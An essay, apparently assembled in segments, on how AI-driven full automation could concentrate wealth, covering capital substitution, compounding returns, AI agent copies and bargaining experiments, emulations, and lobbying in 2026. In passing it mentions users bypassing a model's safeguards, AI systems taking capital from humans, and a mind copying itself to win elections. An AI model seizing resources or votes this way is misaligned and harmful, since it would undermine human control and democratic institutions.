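*Y* = *KL* / (*K* + *L*).

Suppose each unit of capital or labour earns what one more unit would add to output. If *L* is 1, the wage is *K*²/(*K* + 1)² and the return on a unit of capital is 1/(*K* + 1)². With 2 units of capital, the wage is 0.44, the return is 0.11, and the owners of capital receive a third of all income. If they double their capital to 4 units, the wage rises to 0.64 and the return falls to 0.04. The owners' share of income drops to a fifth, and their total income falls from 0.22 to 0.16.

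A single owner still gains by saving, because she ends up with more units of capital and hardly affects the return on each. Trammell and Patel compare the owners to people selling water from desert oases. Each seller can profit by digging another well, but if they all dig until the desert becomes a swamp, the price of water collapses and the benefit goes to everyone who drinks the water.

Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do, so that

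*Y* = *L* + *aK*.

Each unit of capital adds *a* to output, however many units there already are, so further saving no longer lowers the owners' return. If *a* is 0.25 and *L* is 1, the owners of 2 units again receive a third of all income. With 4 units they receive half, and with 200 units 98 per cent. The wage stays at 1 throughout, while total output grows to about fifty times the wage. Capital and labour are now gross substitutes, meaning that accumulating capital raises its share of income.

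Piketty thinks capital and labour have been substitutes for centuries. Most economists disagree, as do Trammell and Patel, who cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. The review found robustly that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Among the most advanced economies, those with more capital per worker also tend to have a smaller share of income going to capital. Inventors work mainly on saving labour, which would make little sense if labour were not the scarce input.

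Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when both had less capital relative to output than before or since. If capital and labour were complements, this scarcity should have raised capital's share of income, but the share dipped. Trammell and Patel think the unusually heavy regulation of capital in those years may explain the dip. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who left out housing, adjusted for depreciation and prices, and found that the amount of capital and its share of income had moved in opposite directions, as they would if capital and labour were complements.

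### Who owns the capital now

If capital's share of income rises, the effect on inequality depends on who owns the capital. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They originally gave 0.83 for wealth, from a 2023 report by the bank UBS, but Trammell corrected it on 6 January 2026 because the report had gone offline and its figure was so far from other estimates that he suspected an error.

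If all income came from capital and every kind of capital were equally productive, income would become as unequal as wealth, with a Gini of about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect a higher figure because poorer families own less productive kinds of capital. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or electricity. Corporate capital is much better placed to benefit, and far fewer people own it.

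In 2023 the richest 1 per cent of American households owned 54 per cent of the listed shares that households held, and the poorest half owned 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel infer a Gini coefficient well over 0.9. The poorest half still owned about 1 per cent in January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the richest 0.1 per cent held $24.89 trillion in wealth of all kinds in the third quarter of 2025, nearly six times as much as the poorest half.

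Ordinary savers also have little access to unlisted companies, which held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and 19 per cent by the time of the essay. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) adds that AI services are even more unequally distributed than capital, because training costs leave a handful of developers in control of the market. However, this is concentration among firms, and a dominant firm can have millions of shareholders, as Trammell points out in a June 2026 discussion on Patel's podcast.

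### Four conditions for a stable gap

Wealth gaps do not widen just because they start out large. Trammell and Patel say that after full automation, income inequality would stabilise if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and suffered no shocks to their wealth. Every fortune would then grow at the same rate. The Gini coefficient for income might settle at 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

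People probably won't all save at the same rate. The rich have usually saved more, and economists disagree about why, but the reason hardly matters here, because once nearly all income comes from capital, anyone who keeps saving at a higher rate than other people will eventually be among the richest.

They also doubt that large and small investors will earn equal returns. Much of each year's economic growth comes from small, young companies that take customers from older ones, and these companies are usually still private while they grow fastest. If a company's value lies in secret technology, small investors cannot easily judge what it is worth, and publishing the details would destroy some of that value. The company therefore has good reason to raise money privately from a few large investors who can examine the technology. Extreme inequality would strengthen this incentive, since a company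 gains little by selling shares to people who have almost nothing to invest.

At present, these young companies also change who the richest people are, because their founders and early employees make new fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when AI systems start companies instead, since the owners of those systems would collect the gains.

By June 2026, Trammell sounded less worried about unequal returns. He said that private firms made up well under 20 per cent of the value of US companies, excluding tiny ones, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably list their shares soon. AI might also reduce the cost of the disclosures required of listed companies. A fund that holds shares in every listed company already gives a small saver roughly the same return as a billionaire who invests in it.

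The same reasoning applies to countries. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly by importing machines and methods that make their plentiful labour more productive. If machines no longer need workers, this advantage disappears, and each country's relative income per person stays roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

### A family with 1 per cent of everything

Suppose that a family owns 1 per cent of all capital, earns 20 per cent a year on it and saves 90 per cent of what it earns. Its wealth grows by 18 per cent a year. Everyone else earns 18 per cent and saves 60 per cent of it, so their wealth grows by 10.8 per cent. The ratio of the family's wealth to everyone else's starts at 1/99, and after *t* years it is

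(1/99) × (1.18/1.108)ᵗ.

The family owns half of everything when this ratio reaches 1, which happens when

*t* = ln 99 / ln(1.18/1.108) ≈ 73 years.

Taking away one advantage at a time shows which matters more.

| The family's advantage | Family's yearly growth | Everyone else's | Years until it owns half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves more and earns more | 18% | 10.8% | 73 |
| Saves more, same 18% return | 16.2% | 10.8% | 97 |
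| Earns more, same 60% saving | 12% | 10.8% | 427 |
| None | 10.8% | 10.8% | Never |

With these numbers, cutting the family's return to the 18 per cent that everyone else earns would delay the process by only 24 years, while making the family save at the same rate as everyone else would delay it by more than three centuries. The heirs could also stop the process by saving only 54 per cent of their 20 per cent return. The family's wealth would then grow by 10.8 per cent a year and its share would stay at 1 per cent.

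The example assumes that returns stay near 20 per cent while the amount of capital grows enormously. By the seventy-third year, everyone outside the family would own about 1,800 times what they started with. In an economy where tools still need human workers, returns would have collapsed long before then.

It also assumes that the family never suffers a disastrous loss. If the family had a 2 per cent chance each year of losing everything, it would have only about a 23 per cent chance of keeping its fortune for 73 years. Economists use such losses to explain why inequality has not grown without limit. Tran (2026), in *Uneven Growth*, presents a model by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo in which automation raises the return on wealth, but every fortune has some chance of being reset to zero. Those resets keep the distribution of wealth from widening for ever.

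Death also limits wealth concentration in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026). The simulated households earn persistently different returns, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Without redistributive taxes, the wealth Gini settles at about 0.63, and the richest 1 per cent own about 24 per cent of the wealth. It settles because some households die each period and poorer ones replace them. On average, a household with unusually high returns also loses about half of that advantage within eight years. A perpetual trust with the same AI managers might avoid both limits. The simulation also treats capital and labour as complements, so it does not test what Trammell and Patel expect to happen when the two become substitutes.

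### Inheritance without wages

Today young people who inherit nothing can still earn wages, save some of them and own capital by the time they retire. Trammell and Patel call this the main way wealth now moves between generations. If wages became a negligible part of income, a child's place in the distribution would depend almost entirely on how much wealth the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. Parents could no longer help their children much by giving them education, contacts or good habits. The families with rare surnames in Clark and Cummins's English data seem to have relied on these after their fortunes shrank.

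The age at which people inherit would also matter. If a fortune grew by 18 per cent a year, an heir would receive about 143 times as much at 60 as at 30. The old would be far richer than the young unless parents started giving their wealth away much earlier.

Whether a family could recover from spending its fortune depends on how much it spends and how it behaves afterwards, though Trammell and Patel say it could essentially never recover. If the family in the example spent half of its wealth in one year and then resumed its old habits, it would regain its former share in about 11 years. If its heirs instead saved and earned like everyone else, they would stay at half of that share permanently. An heir who spent everything would have nothing left to compound and no meaningful wage to start again with.

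Rich parents would therefore have stronger reasons to stop their heirs from spending quickly. Trammell and Patel expect them to do this with trusts, and perhaps with AI systems that can commit to a policy more firmly than people can. They also expect foundations that spend slowly to receive a growing share of income. US foundations must generally spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, but one that earned 20 per cent could meet this requirement and still grow by about 15 per cent, compared with 10.8 per cent for most people in the example.

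### What the Kelly rule adds

Two families can save equally and have the same investments available, yet one can grow richer than the other by taking the right amount of risk. Once AI systems give investment advice, people with the same budget should be able to buy equally good advice. Trammell and Patel therefore expect individual genius to stop mattering, but an owner's willingness to take risks would still matter.

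Suppose that every year an investment either triples the money put into it or loses all of it, with equal chances. A family puts a fraction *f* of its fortune into it and keeps the rest in cash. One good year and one bad year together multiply the fortune by

(1 + 2*f*)(1 − *f*).

Investing everything gives the highest average return, but a single bad year wipes out the family's fortune. If the family invests half its fortune each year, a good year doubles the fortune and a bad year halves it, so it typically doesn't grow. A cautious family that invests a tenth grows its fortune by about 3.9 per cent a year. Investing a quarter gives the fastest long-run growth, about 6.1 per cent a year. If two families started with equal wealth, then after two centuries with equal numbers of good and bad years, the one that invested a quarter would be about 59 times as rich as the cautious one.

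The Kelly rule sets the fraction of wealth to put into a risky investment by maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. A family that dislikes risk may reasonably prefer to invest less. Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow this rule are almost certain to own nearly everything eventually. If the rich can also earn higher returns, only those who start out richest can end up in this group.

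The founder's instructions could therefore work against her family. Her ban on selling the freight company forces her heirs to keep part of the fortune in one business whatever its prospects, even though following the Kelly rule might mean selling most of the company.

### A rising capital share may stop rising

Albrecht accepts that AI could make capital a better substitute for labour, and that the capital share could then rise substantially. He thinks Trammell and Patel jump from there to the conclusion that it would reach 100 per cent. For labour's share to fall to zero, either capital and labour must become perfectly interchangeable, leaving people without even a relative advantage at anything, or capital must grow without limit relative to labour. The second requires investors to find it worth adding more capital no matter how much they already own.

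Investors need a return that compensates them for waiting, perhaps 3 per cent a year, and makes up for the value their machines lose. AI equipment can lose 30 per cent of its value in a year, mostly because better equipment replaces it. At that rate, the return before depreciation would have to stay above 33 per cent for ever. Albrecht points out that faster progress makes machines better substitutes for workers but also makes last year's machines obsolete sooner, which raises the return investors need.

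A model between the two earlier ones shows how accumulation could stop part of the way. Let

*Y* = (√(*aK*) + √*L*)².

In the intermediate range, capital replaces labour fairly easily but imperfectly. The return before depreciation is *a*/*s*, where *s* is the capital share, so it falls towards *a* as the share rises towards 100 per cent. If *a* is 25 per cent, the return reaches the 33 per cent hurdle when *s* is 25/33, about 76 per cent, and investors stop adding capital. If *a* is 35 per cent, they never stop, because the return stays above the hurdle. Albrecht thinks the world would spend a long time in this range even if it eventually reached the extreme. He also argues that a tax on capital, Trammell and Patel's main remedy, would hurt workers during this period.

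A capital share of 76 per cent would be almost as good for the founder's family as 100 per cent, but lower returns would matter more. If the family earned only 3 per cent after depreciation and everyone else 2.7 per cent, with the same saving rates as in the example, it would need about 435 years to own half of all capital. So if Albrecht is right, the family's rise would be slower but still possible.

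Trammell and Patel also do not claim that full automation is close. In a note added on 8 January 2026, they cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The researchers' combined answers give a 25 per cent chance that machines will be able to fully automate all human work by 2058, with a median date just after 2100.

Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* that automation could also run short of money if it cuts wages too quickly, because workers' savings help pay for the machines that replace them. They define "breakaway" as the point at which income from machines produces enough saving to pay for further automation without workers' savings.

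Suppose total income is 100 and further automation needs 20 of investment a year. The owners of machines receive 40 and save 40 per cent of it, or 16, so the other 4 must come from workers' savings. If the owners' income rises to 50, they save 20 and can fund the investment alone. They could do so even if total income fell to 95, as long as they received 50 of it. In Edhan and Hellman's model, adding AI workers always increases the owners' saving, but it may raise or lower total wages, depending on how easily AI replaces people. Average pay in the remaining jobs can rise even while total wages fall. The model divides people by their source of income, so it does not show whether one family's wealth would outgrow the others'.

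### Work that people want from people

Some economists expect human work to stay valuable because it will be scarce. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, the economist Ben Jones argues that automation has always created new bottlenecks that only people could clear, and that well-paid work will survive around them. The technology writer Ben Thompson, replying to Trammell and Patel in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, bases his case on people's preferences instead. According to Slashdot's summary, *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds their logic sound but thinks people will still want human company and things made by humans.

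In the discussion on Patel's podcast, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, described some experimental evidence for such a preference. Participants offered real money for an art print. When they believed only one copy existed, they offered much more for a human artist's print than for an AI system's. When they believed there were 500 copies, offers for the human print fell a lot, while offers for the AI print did not change. Imas thinks the single print gave buyers a sense of connection with the artist. He imagines a large "relational" sector in which, for example, software does all of a doctor's paperwork and analysis but patients pay extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis.

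Trammell shows how far this could go in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), his follow-up to the essay with Patel. He supposes that people value machine-made goods *K* and human services *L* according to

*u* = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ).

These preferences do not strongly favour human service, since machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one. But prices depend on what one more unit is worth. With *L* fixed at 1, human services account for about 9 per cent of spending when *K* is 1, 52 per cent when *K* is 5 and 99 per cent when *K* is 10. As *K* grows, machine-made goods become so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to people who sing, teach or play football.

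He nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero. The formula treats machine-made goods as a single product that people grow tired of, whereas machines could keep inventing new products. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people bought new inventions such as cars and smartphones. In the United States today, the arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of the economy, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6 per cent.

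Human services also take up customers' time. Few people would sit through a dull film even if it were free, and a human performance might be just as unappealing beside far better machine-made entertainment. Some demands for capital, such as for armies, legal battles and longer lives, may have no natural limit. The people who never tire of accumulating will save the most, so they will come to own most of the wealth, and their tastes will account for a growing share of total spending.

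Evidence from computing is mixed. In the podcast discussion, Patel mentions a finding by the economist Chad Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen even though the number of transistors has grown perhaps a trillionfold. This suggests that people reach a point where they have enough of a plentiful good. But Patel also says that Nvidia's H100 chip costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips have come out since. Imas stresses that nobody has good data on how much extra people would pay to keep humans involved in most services, so neither side can settle the question yet.

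Labour's share of income can also fall without wages falling. In the model where machines do everything workers can, the wage stays constant while labour's share shrinks towards zero, and in the intermediate model the wage rises. On 9 January 2026, Trammell and Patel clarified that people might still work after full automation and might earn very high wages. A worker could therefore be much better off than today and still fall ever further behind the owners of capital. Even if capital's share of income stayed at 40 per cent, a family that owned half of all capital would receive a fifth of national income.

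### The assumptions about property

The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, and calls it "basic math". He objects to the premises, including several he thinks they never state. In his view, the argument assumes that people will survive and prosper among machines that outperform them at everything. It also assumes that people will remain the main owners of capital, rather than losing it to the AI systems, and will still be able to make sensible decisions about it. Finally, it assumes that everyone will keep respecting private property on any scale, even when someone claims to own a galaxy.

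He finds this last assumption especially odd in an essay that calls for heavy taxes on wealth. If voters still controlled the government, he would expect them to tax or confiscate the largest fortunes. If they did not, whoever had taken control would decide what happened to property. The family in the example would face this problem throughout the 73 years, because a growing part of its wealth would consist of legal claims that everyone else had less and less reason to honour.

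He also questions the role of heirs, since a civilisation advanced enough to automate everything would probably have cured ageing, and the rich might never die and pass on their wealth. That would weaken the essay's argument about inheritance but strengthen its argument about persistence, because an owner who lived for ever would not have to leave the fortune to a child who might squander it.

thezvi thinks Albrecht's analysis misses the point, because Albrecht asks how easily capital can replace labour in a world where it already has. But thezvi doubts that inequality in itself would matter much in such a world. He would not mind other people owning galaxies if he and his family had a thousand times their present wealth and never grew old. He makes an exception for political power, and thinks people are often right to fear that great wealth will buy it.

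## How wealth buys faster learning and more copies of AI minds

The family that came to own half of everything in 73 years earned 20 per cent a year while everyone else earned 18. Better staff could produce a gap like that, but hiring and training skilled people has always been slow, even for the rich. If the freight company wants a hundred more good depot managers, it has to find them, outbid their employers and spend years teaching them the business. If its managers were AI systems, it could rent more computers and start a hundred copies of the best one the same afternoon. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes this as turning capital into computing, and computing into equivalents of a firm's top staff.

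### What a billion dollars would buy

Suppose a copy of an AI costs $5 an hour to run. Running it all year takes 8,760 hours and costs $43,800, so $1 billion pays for about 22,800 copies. Together they work as many hours as 100,000 full-time workers.

The $5 is an assumption, though it is in line with recent prices. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* lists Sol, the strongest version of that model, at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. An agent that read 400,000 tokens and wrote 100,000 in an hour would cost $5. Luna, the cheapest version, would process the same amount of text for $1, so the billion would pay for about 114,000 copies. Nobody has yet shown that either model could manage a depot for a year without help.

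### When the loop compounds

More money buys more copies, which gather more experience. If the experience raises the owner's returns, those returns pay for still more copies.

This loop widens the relative gap between large and small owners only if profit grows faster than the number of copies. Suppose that *n* copies earn a profit proportional to *n*ᵏ. If *k* is 1, an owner with a hundred times as many copies earns a hundred times as much, so the ratio between the two fortunes stays the same. If *k* is 1.1, the large owner earns about 158 times as much, and the ratio grows. If *k* is 0.5, the large owner earns only ten times as much. Each extra copy then adds less profit than the one before, and the loop stops when the next copy would not earn back its $43,800.

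Copies of one model may be too similar to keep *k* high. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) separates three advantages an owner of AI agents can have: being able to use them at all, having better ones and having more of them. The paper cites research in which very similar agents increasingly duplicated each other's work, so that returns to adding more could fall sharply. Groups of varied agents did better. Twenty thousand copies of one depot manager would probably have many of the same ideas, and the company would have far more managers than depots.

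Pooled experience pushes *k* up, because costs tend to fall as experience accumulates. Fixed expenses also push *k* up. Trammell and Patel note that the rich will earn higher returns if the advice they need grows more slowly than their wealth. If the computing needed to work out a good investment plan costs $1 million, that is 0.1 per cent of a $1 billion fortune but 10 per cent of a $10 million one. Small savers could share the expense through a fund.

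A trading firm with years of private research might also get more out of the same AI budget than a newcomer. Trammell and Patel expect this advantage to fade as the research goes out of date. They give the example of the Knights Templar, who were big investors in their day but would be unlikely to make especially good use of AI advice now.

### Who can rent the best models

If anyone can rent the same model at the same price, a shopkeeper with $43,800 can have one AI manager as good as any of the founder's 22,800. The founder's only advantage is having more of them. If developers or governments reserve the strongest models for a few customers, those customers will also have better managers.

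Something like this happened in June 2026. President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of advanced models for up to 30 days before release. His administration then ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The New Indian Express's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, Anthropic could not reliably tell who was a foreign national, so it cut off everyone. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners that officials had approved. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US* puts the number of partners at 20. On the same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

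Officials cited security, fearing that hackers would use the models to find flaws in software that important networks depend on. Anthropic believes the government acted after learning that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, and promised a wider release within weeks.

These rules sorted customers by nationality and by their role in defending computer networks. The founder's heirs could not have simply bought access, though they might have qualified if they had owned a power grid. If access permanently required official approval, good relations with the government would become a valuable family asset.

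Developers get access first. HuffPost Greece's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, relaying a report by Axios, describes unreleased models at both companies that perform considerably better than the public ones. The companies are struggling to provide the safety assurances that a wide release would need. Meanwhile, whoever controls a developer could use such a model internally if the company judged that safe.

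Models with published weights limit how long this advantage lasts, because they trail the best closed models by only a few months. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe says that many fears about AI safety are genuine, but that the large American developers also have a commercial interest in rules that hold back cheaper rivals.

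### Bargaining with unequal agents

How much is a better model worth to its owner? Several experiments have tested this by letting AI agents haggle.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees told an AI interviewer what they wanted to sell and buy. Each then got an AI agent with $100 to spend, and the agents traded without further human help in four parallel versions of the same market. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, people were randomly assigned either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, with equal odds. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

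The people with the weaker agent mostly did not notice. Participants rated the deals made by the two models as equally fair. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. The sums were small and the traders were colleagues, so the result may not carry over to companies with more at stake.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. They compared deals between two strong agents with deals between a strong and a weak one. Weak sellers received 9.5 per cent less on average, while weak buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more. Even 2 per cent can matter a lot to a company with thin margins. If the freight company spends $100 million a year on supplies and makes $5 million in profit, paying 2 per cent more would cut its profit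 to $3 million.

Zhu and his colleagues also found that buyers' agents negotiated smaller discounts when they had larger budgets. Discounts at the highest and lowest budgets differed by nearly nine percentage points. A rich owner might therefore do better by not telling the agent how much it could spend. The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not make the same mistake.

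In a larger experiment, moving from the least capable models to the middle tier prevented most loss-making contracts, and the best models did only slightly better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew how well a product would sell bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and none for the best models.

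When both models came from the same developer, the more capable one took the larger share of the gains. When they came from different developers, who made the model predicted the split better than how capable it was. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to the other developers' best models. The level of patience set in the agents' prompts had the biggest influence on the split. An owner can change that setting for free, although the best choice varied with the model and with whether it was buying or selling.

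The instructions people give AI agents may affect how well the agents bargain. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them, and the results varied at least as much as when people bargained in person. Some participants were much better than others at getting an agent to pursue what they wanted. In Project Deal, however, telling an agent to haggle aggressively made no significant difference.

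People who bargain for themselves do not always lose to a language model. *PieArena* (2026) set people against models in several negotiations. The people took about 40 per cent of the available gains in one negotiation and about 54 per cent in another, over hiring, where the difference between the two sides could have been chance.

These advantages also depend on the other side having weaker AI. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when the seller had Opus and the buyer had Haiku, but $18.63 when both had Opus. The founder's heirs would gain from a better negotiator only until their suppliers rented one too.

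### Does AI level people up?

Several studies of people using AI as a tool have found that it narrows differences in skill. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. With it, they solved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced workers gained most, and the best gained little. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. That half took about 40 per cent less time, and graders rated their work 18 per cent better. The weaker writers gained more.

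Running a business may be different. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a random half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser they could consult on their phones. On average, it made no difference. Businesses that were already doing well did about 15 per cent better with it, while those that were struggling did about 8 per cent worse, perhaps because their owners asked for help with harder problems.

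Sharp and colleagues doubt that the levelling found among employees would last once agents handle whole jobs with little human involvement. Even if it did, it would not necessarily help workers catch up with owners. The customer-support assistant appears to have spread the best workers' methods to newcomers, and the company kept the assistant. If the freight company did the same with its best dispatchers, its other dispatchers would improve, but the family would own the system that had learned from the best ones.

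### When workers can be copied

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, who doubts that immortal AI would keep its makers' values, explores what might happen to an economy full of copyable workers. These workers are emulations, or "ems". Engineers would make an em by scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer, and the model would think and act much as the person did.

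Suppose an em's work is worth $40 an hour and the computer it runs on costs $5 an hour. Anyone who makes another copy gains $35 an hour, so people keep making copies. The extra workers compete for jobs, and wages fall until an hour's work pays about $5 and another copy is no longer worth making. If computers then become cheaper, wages fall again. Human wages don't usually fall this way, because raising and educating a person takes about twenty years.

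The same competition would favour a small number of originals. If two ems cost the same to run and one did slightly more work, employers would copy the better one. Hanson expects most ems to descend from perhaps a thousand people, and each person's copies to form a "clan" that shares a reputation. He expects the economy to double every month or so. Ordinary people would lose their jobs, but those who owned shares or land could grow rich without working.

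Nobody can currently make an em, a computer emulation of a human brain. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. A wiring diagram is also far short of a working mind. But Hanson's argument about wages depends only on employers being able to copy workers cheaply, so it would also apply to AI managers good enough to replace people.

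### Who would gain from the copies

Owners of computers would gain most while computers were scarce. If factories could not build them fast enough, employers would bid up the rent on each machine until it approached $40 an hour, and the machine's owner would collect the extra $35. Once computers became plentiful, this profit would disappear and customers would benefit from lower prices.

An original could stay profitable for longer. Suppose the best em does 1 per cent more work than the next best. At a wage of $5 an hour, its owner could charge employers a licence fee of about 5 cents an hour before they switched to the next best. A copy working around the clock would bring in only $438 a year, but 100 million copies would bring in almost $44 billion. If a founder was the best in the world at some common kind of work, a scan of herself left to her trust might be worth more than her company.

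The copies could collect that fee themselves if the law let them own themselves and their clan stayed united. Without that unity, owning themselves would be worth little. A copy that earned $5.10 an hour and cost $5 an hour to run would save $876 a year, so it would need 50 years to save enough to run another copy for one year. Most of the income would still go to the owners of the machines, land and power stations.

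### Property, support and votes

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom ask what would happen if digital minds had the same rights as people. They observe that human populations take decades to double, whereas digital minds could multiply as fast as someone could supply the hardware. Many institutions depend on slow population growth, though no one planned this.

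Suppose, for example, that a state pays every person, including each AI copy, a basic income of $10,000 a year, and that a copy costs $4,380 a year to run. Each new copy would bring in $5,620 a year more than it cost, so a million copies would make about $5.6 billion a year for whoever controlled them. The state would have to limit copying or reduce the payment until it barely covered the cost of running a copy.

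Elections would have a similar weakness if AI copies could vote. In a country with 50 million human voters, a single mind could win every vote by making 51 million copies of itself. This would cost $255 million if each copy had to run for only an hour, at $5 an hour, and about $2.2 trillion if the law required every voter to have existed for a year. A rich family could exploit this only if the copies voted as it wished, which is more likely if the family owned them or had chosen the mind they came from.

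Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources between humans and digital minds that get far more well-being from each unit: give everything to humans, give everything to the digital minds, or give humans 0.01 per cent and the digital minds the rest. They do not conclude that people should refuse to share. The third option gives the digital minds almost all they could have, and it might also satisfy most human wishes, because an economy run by digital minds could be many orders of magnitude larger than today's. But the human share would satisfy people only if it reached all of them, and a single family might own most of it.

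### The founder as an adviser

A family that cannot emulate its founder might settle for an imitation. Companies already sell simple imitations. HereAfter AI has offered an app that records a person's life stories and lets relatives ask the recordings questions, and Delphi has let authors and coaches offer chatbots trained on their own material. People use these products for conversation and advice, which are much easier than running a company.

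An article in FFI Practitioner describes a hypothetical AI imitation of a founder, trained on the founder's papers, that would advise the family on its business. Patricia Annino, the trusts lawyer who wrote it, thinks the accuracy of the imitation's answers matters less than whether anyone feels free to disagree with them. Families already struggle when a living founder's influence stops the next generation from learning to make decisions, and she worries that an imitation would prolong that influence indefinitely. She names no family that has used one.

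Accuracy would still matter if the imitation had money to spend. In Project Deal, an agent working from an interview of less than ten minutes bought one employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had matched his taste but failed to recognize that he had no use for a second one. A founder would leave far more material, but most of it would concern decisions she had already faced.

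Copies of the founder's imitation, at $43,800 a year each, could advise all two hundred companies in her trust for about $8.8 million a year. They would probably do more for her control than for the family's returns, because an imitation that stayed faithful to her would fall behind the newer models that competitors used. The heirs might also find it hard to tell when its advice had become bad. Patel expects full automation to worsen an old problem in firms, where managers know everything about the business and shareholders know almost nothing. Heirs who had let the imitation decide for thirty years would be in the same position as those shareholders.

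## How wealth could become lasting political power, and who would hold it

Even if the founder's family came to own half of everything, it would still need a government to enforce its claims, and that government could tax its wealth away. To prevent this, the family could try to influence the government with lobbyists and campaign money, or it could own something the state cannot run without. In the extreme case, it could command forces strong enough to let it ignore the state.

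### What money bought in 2026

AI companies already lobby and pay for election campaigns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia reported spending a total of $5.79 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Because the companies used different accounting methods, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, puts the total at about $7.5 million, up 61 per cent in a year. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

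These sums are tiny for such companies. In the first nine months of 2026, Nvidia spent about one dollar on lobbying for every million dollars of its market value. It could easily spend a hundred times as much, but nobody knows whether its influence would grow in proportion.

Much more money went into the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, committees that can spend without limit but cannot give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future, a network whose funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation. Its rival, Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First at least $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Elon Musk alone spent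 more than $445 million on the elections.

The networks spent the most on the Democratic primary in Manhattan in which Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, was running. He lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But many of its candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Backing a winner did not always secure their support, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

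The Bores race also cost the network a second $25 million donation from Brockman, who backed out amid protests from OpenAI's employees. If AI systems did all of a company's work, its owner would have no employees who could protest.

Money may be more useful for stopping laws than for passing them. NDTV Profit points out that a federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman noted that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. An already rich family mostly wants things to stay as they are, and it might need only a few well-placed allies to defeat a new wealth tax.

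### Does policy follow the rich?

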